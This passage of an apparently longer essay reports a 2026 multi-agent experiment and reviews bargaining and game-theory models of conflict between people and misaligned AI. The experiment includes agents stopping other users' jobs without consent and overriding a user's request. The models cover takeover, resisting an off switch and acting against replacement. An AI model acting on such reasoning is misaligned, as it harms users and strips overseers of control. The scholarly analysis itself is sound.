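*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested a situation closer to that of states, in which each user had a separate agent, the agents had to share a scarce resource, and no agent was in charge. It compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone, using 77 scenarios and up to five models. The table shows results for two Claude models when the agents in a team could talk to each other. The clinic figures give the share of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost a slot got a new one. The other figures give the value achieved as a share of the best possible.

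| What the agents shared | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| A queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A clinic's calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In another set of scenarios, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. At least one agent overrode the request in 65 to 77 percent of team runs, depending on the model. Agents in teams often placed the order before reading a message that explained the request.

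Agents built on different models behaved very differently under the same conditions. When they shared a computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times on average, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually produced more value overall, and a great power might likewise claim that its intervention served everyone. The agents' behavior therefore depended on their training as well as on the lack of an authority, which counts against relying on law alone and ignoring values.

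Shared rules worked well in one setting. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent without a leader, compared with 84.3 percent for teams with a coordinator. But in the group bookings, rules against overriding others helped only somewhat, and overrides continued. Blocking an order until the agent had read its messages worked better. When the researchers reran failed team attempts, Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73 percent of them with this block, compared with 46 percent without it.

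That block is unlike a law because the agents could not choose to break it. Someone who controlled the booking system had to install it, and no one has that kind of control over the system in which great powers act.

Neither experiment shows much about agents with real independence. The researchers set the tasks, supplied the computers and decided when each run ended. The agents owned nothing and started each run afresh, so they had no reputation to protect and no reason to fear retaliation later. Even the safety lead had that role only because the researchers had told the manager to appoint one, and the other agents went along with it.

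## Models of bargaining with AI agents that no court can punish

The agents in those two experiments could not resist the people running them. Several researchers have studied agents that could by borrowing models that political scientists and economists use to explain why states fight, trade and tax. The models treat each side as a calculating bargainer and leave out affection and respect for the law. Any restraint the models predict should therefore hold even for an AI that cares nothing for people.

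### Why rational enemies should settle

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides want. Suppose two players must divide $100. Either can start a fight that costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 on average to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

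In Fearon's account, conflicting goals explain only what the two sides are bargaining over. To explain a war, one also has to show why they didn't find a deal. Many arguments about AI, however, rest on the assumption that conflicting goals are enough to cause a war.

One possible reason is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and may gain by bluffing. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russians by explaining how it planned to win, because that would have spoiled the plan.

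The other main reason is that one side may later want to break the deal, and nobody can stop it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon also considers stakes that can't be divided, such as a throne, but thinks states can usually get around this by adding money or other issues to the bargain. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems.

These problems make war possible but not certain. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The models can therefore suggest when peace with an AI would be fragile, but not whether it would fail.

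### How a shift in power spoils a bargain

Suppose people and an AI share resources worth 1 in each period, and both value the next period at 0.9 of the present one. If they fight now, people have an even chance of winning all the resources permanently. Each side loses 0.1 per period by fighting, so fighting is worth an average of 0.4 per period to people.

From the next period on, people would have only a 0.1 chance of winning. The AI would have a 0.9 chance and lose the same amount by fighting, so war would be worth 0.8 per period to it. It would concede at most 0.2.

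| People's choice | First period | Each later period | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4.0 |
| Keep the peace on the best possible terms | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1 + 0.9 × 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.8 |

People do better by fighting, even if the AI gives them everything today. Yet each side would get 5 instead of the 4 it gets from war if the AI could commit to an even split forever. The AI can't make that commitment, because once it is strong it can get 0.8 per period by fighting and has no reason to settle for 0.5.

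The declining side in this example fights because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger. As Fearon points out, it doesn't need to fear a later attack to make this choice. Nobody in the example is mistaken or unusually aggressive.

The example assumes that both sides know the odds, that power shifts all at once, that people act as one and that the winner never loses control. It also gives people the most the AI would ever concede. In Fearon's model the rising side makes the demands, so with these numbers people would later get nothing, and peace would be worth only 1 to them.

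Modest changes can make peace possible:

- **A smaller shift:** People would prefer the best possible peace if their later chance of winning stayed above about 0.23.
- **A costlier war:** They would also prefer it if fighting cost each side more than about 0.16 per period.
- **A slower shift:** If people's chance fell by 0.1 per period, the AI could give them everything for four periods and 0.2 after that. This would be worth about 4.75 to them, more than the 4.0 from fighting. If the AI made the demands, the shift would have to be slower still.

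A rising power can also avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, as an example of this. The remedy can be disastrous for a third party, as it was for Poland in 1772, when Russia, Prussia and Austria took their compensation from its territory.

Repetition does not always help either. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The repeated-game condition for keeping a treaty depends on the victim surviving to punish the cheat, so if one shot can end the game, the promise is not safe however patient the players are.

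### Would people and AI go to war?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can plan strategically and are roughly as powerful as humanity. He leaves out far stronger systems because such a one-sided conflict can be explained without a theory of bargaining.

Goldstein expects power to shift quickly because AI systems tend to improve as developers use more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and the systems may start improving themselves. Sudden jumps are especially dangerous because, as in the worked example, they leave no time for a series of smaller bargains.

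Some of the most obvious compromises would shift the balance of power. An AI that agreed to an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and so would people who let an AI improve itself. Finland faced a similar problem in 1939, when Stalin demanded some small islands near Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more.

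Secrecy would also be a bigger problem than it is between states, because AI abilities are hard to measure and there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from. Goldstein adds that many people may think of AI systems as tools that could never win, and so see no need to bargain with them.

If war did start between people and an AI, it might be hard to limit. States at war often observe limits that both sides recognise, such as a border or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. An AI may have no civilians that people could spare in return for it sparing human civilians, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

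Germany in 1914 could not stop Russia's rise without a war, but people build AI systems and could decide to build weaker ones. Goldstein therefore suggests limiting how fast AI abilities grow. Rival companies and governments would all have to keep to the limit, though each might gain by breaking it, so they would first face a commitment problem among themselves.

### Rights as a way to make peace pay

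Goldstein also hopes that trade would make war less attractive, an idea he develops with the law professor Peter Salib in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. The paper begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by people includes switching an AI off or retraining it to want something else. The game's payoffs are illustrative.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
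|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Both sides therefore attack. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off if they can. Promising not to switch it off doesn't help much either, since people would have good reason to break the promise.

Salib and Goldstein's solution is to give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as corporations already can. An AI could then offer to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and either side could go to court if the other failed to deliver. In their model, each side gains 3 from each such deal, so after 1,667 deals each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

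A court can enforce these deals because they are small. Salib and Goldstein admit that a court could not enforce an agreement between people and AI not to destroy each other, because after a breach "there would be no one left in the aftermath to sue." Only the value of future deals gives an AI a reason to leave the courts in place. The proposal therefore needs an AI that expects to gain a lot from trade, but it doesn't need a court that can punish an AI for trying to take over.

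The figure of 1,667 deals doesn't account for impatience. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed, but that is true only for very patient players. If a player values the next deal at w times the present one, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − w), which is more than 5,000 only if w is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of deals is enough. This requirement is less extreme than it looks if deals are frequent. With one deal a day, it means valuing a deal a year from now at about 80 percent of one today. If each deal brought bigger gains, players could be less patient.

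Even patient players may not keep the peace, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights early, while AI systems are still too weak to be a threat. People would then be giving up benefits of the AI's work that they could have taken, so the grant would be a believable sign that they meant to cooperate.

The most serious risk is that an AI could use its earnings to become strong enough to attack safely. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to copy or improve themselves freely, and would make them disclose how they use computing power. They also argue that without rights an AI of moderate strength would attack anyway, so at worst the rights delay a war. But they acknowledge that people might lose the later war when they could have won the earlier one.

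Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces conflict. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less violence between the two groups today. Trade between states has a more mixed record. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though it risked losing many of its best customers.

### Thompson's four situations

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) imagines a much stronger AI system that aims to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own, and it can either buy or steal it. Thompson then takes away people's defences step by step.

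| Situation | What protects people | What the AI does if this works |
|---|---|---|
| Governments can punish the AI | Sanctions | It buys the zinc |
| Several AIs compete, and people can move | Leaving for a rival's territory | It takes only some of the zinc |
| One AI rules, and people can't leave | Its interest in what they will produce later | It taxes them |
| The AI has only one chance to take anything | Producing no surplus to steal | It pays in advance |

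The threat of sanctions works only if it is believable. If punishing an AI for theft would harm people more than the theft did, they won't punish it, and the AI, expecting this, will steal.

**Competition** can protect people even when no government can punish any of the AIs. Suppose an AI can steal everything and get 10 at once, but then gets only 2 per period because people take their business elsewhere. If it takes less, it gets 6 every period. It will hold back if it values the next period at least half as much as the present one, since (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 1/2. The condition for keeping a treaty has the same form. The protection disappears if the AIs agree not to compete.

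**A single AI** that people can't escape may still limit what it takes, because people who lose everything have little reason to produce more. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler has an interest in his subjects' prosperity. Even so, Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people, but expects it to feed and educate them if that increased their output.

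Leopold II had a similar interest in the Congo's future output, yet his regime may have caused millions of deaths. Thompson could reply that Leopold was too impatient to protect his long-term income, which may be right, but his subjects could not make him more patient.

**Trade on credit** protects people from an AI that won't be around to benefit from their later work. Thompson takes the idea from research on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. If people produce only enough to live on, there is little to steal. An AI that wants more has to pay first and wait for them to produce it. An AI that isn't willing to wait ignores them. Thompson calls this the bleakest situation, though by his own payoffs people seem to do better than when a single AI taxes them.

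Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people cannot credibly threaten sanctions, they have nowhere to go, and the AI is too impatient to care about later gains. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI that knows its developers are about to replace it may act against them quickly, even if it isn't sure its plan will work.

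### An AI that can replace human work

All three proposals depend at least partly on AI systems gaining from trade with people. An AI that could do all human work itself might gain very little, which is an especially serious problem for Thompson's model. In the example above, stealing everything reduced the AI's later income to 2 per period, which gave it a reason not to steal. If robots could do the work and bring in 5.9 per period instead, the AI would refrain from stealing only if it valued the next period at least about 0.98 times as much as the present one.

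If the robots brought in more than 6, the AI would do better by stealing, however patient it was. Patience would make things worse for people, because a patient AI would put more weight on the extra income. Thompson's three conditions therefore depend on a further assumption, that people's future output is worth more to the AI than what it could produce with their resources.

Salib and Goldstein's model has the same weakness. If people had nothing to sell, no series of deals could be worth more than an attack. Goldstein's account of war has less of this weakness, because bargaining there also depends on what each side would lose by fighting. People with nothing to sell could still win concessions if they could do enough damage.

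Bengio and colleagues doubt that this would last, because they expect an AI that wants to preserve itself to keep a deal only until it can take over. They think an invasive species is a better comparison than a predator, which depends on its prey, since developers design AI systems to do the work that people do now. They conclude that nobody should build superintelligent agents before finding a way to make them safe.

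Salib and Goldstein reply that people could remain useful even if AI systems were better at everything. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300. An AI that was short of computer chips might similarly pay people to maintain its servers and use its chips for something more valuable. Thompson makes the same argument about zinc.

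This works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. They can live without advanced chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

The argument also shows only that trade can be better than doing the work oneself, not that it is better than theft. The lawyer can't take over the accountant's office and put a faster machine in it. An AI that could seize people's land and power stations would compare their value, minus what it would lose in seizing them, with its gains from trade. Salib and Goldstein partly answer this by suggesting ways to increase those losses, such as a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked.

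Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to steal, but it might harm them by accident, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to be more careful. But they could pay it only with something it wanted, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that it needs nothing from them.

Salib and Goldstein concede that giving the strongest AI systems rights would not protect people. If the first AI that people consider for rights can already defeat humans while losing almost nothing, they write, "We are dead either way." They think AI systems would have to be extremely powerful before this was true, which would leave a long period in which rights could help.

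People might be safer with many AI systems than with one, even if none of the systems needed human workers. A system that joined in robbing people would have reason to worry about its own property, because a group that has robbed its weakest members once may do it again. This gives some support to Hanson's hope that machines would protect human property to keep their own safe.

That protection would be weakest if there were an obvious line between people and machines. The machines could then unite against people without expecting to turn on one another afterwards, much as European powers conquered Africa while leaving each other's colonies alone. This is a problem for Goldstein's own suggestion of giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. A clear border might help keep a war limited, but it would also make it easier for the machines to agree on whom to attack.
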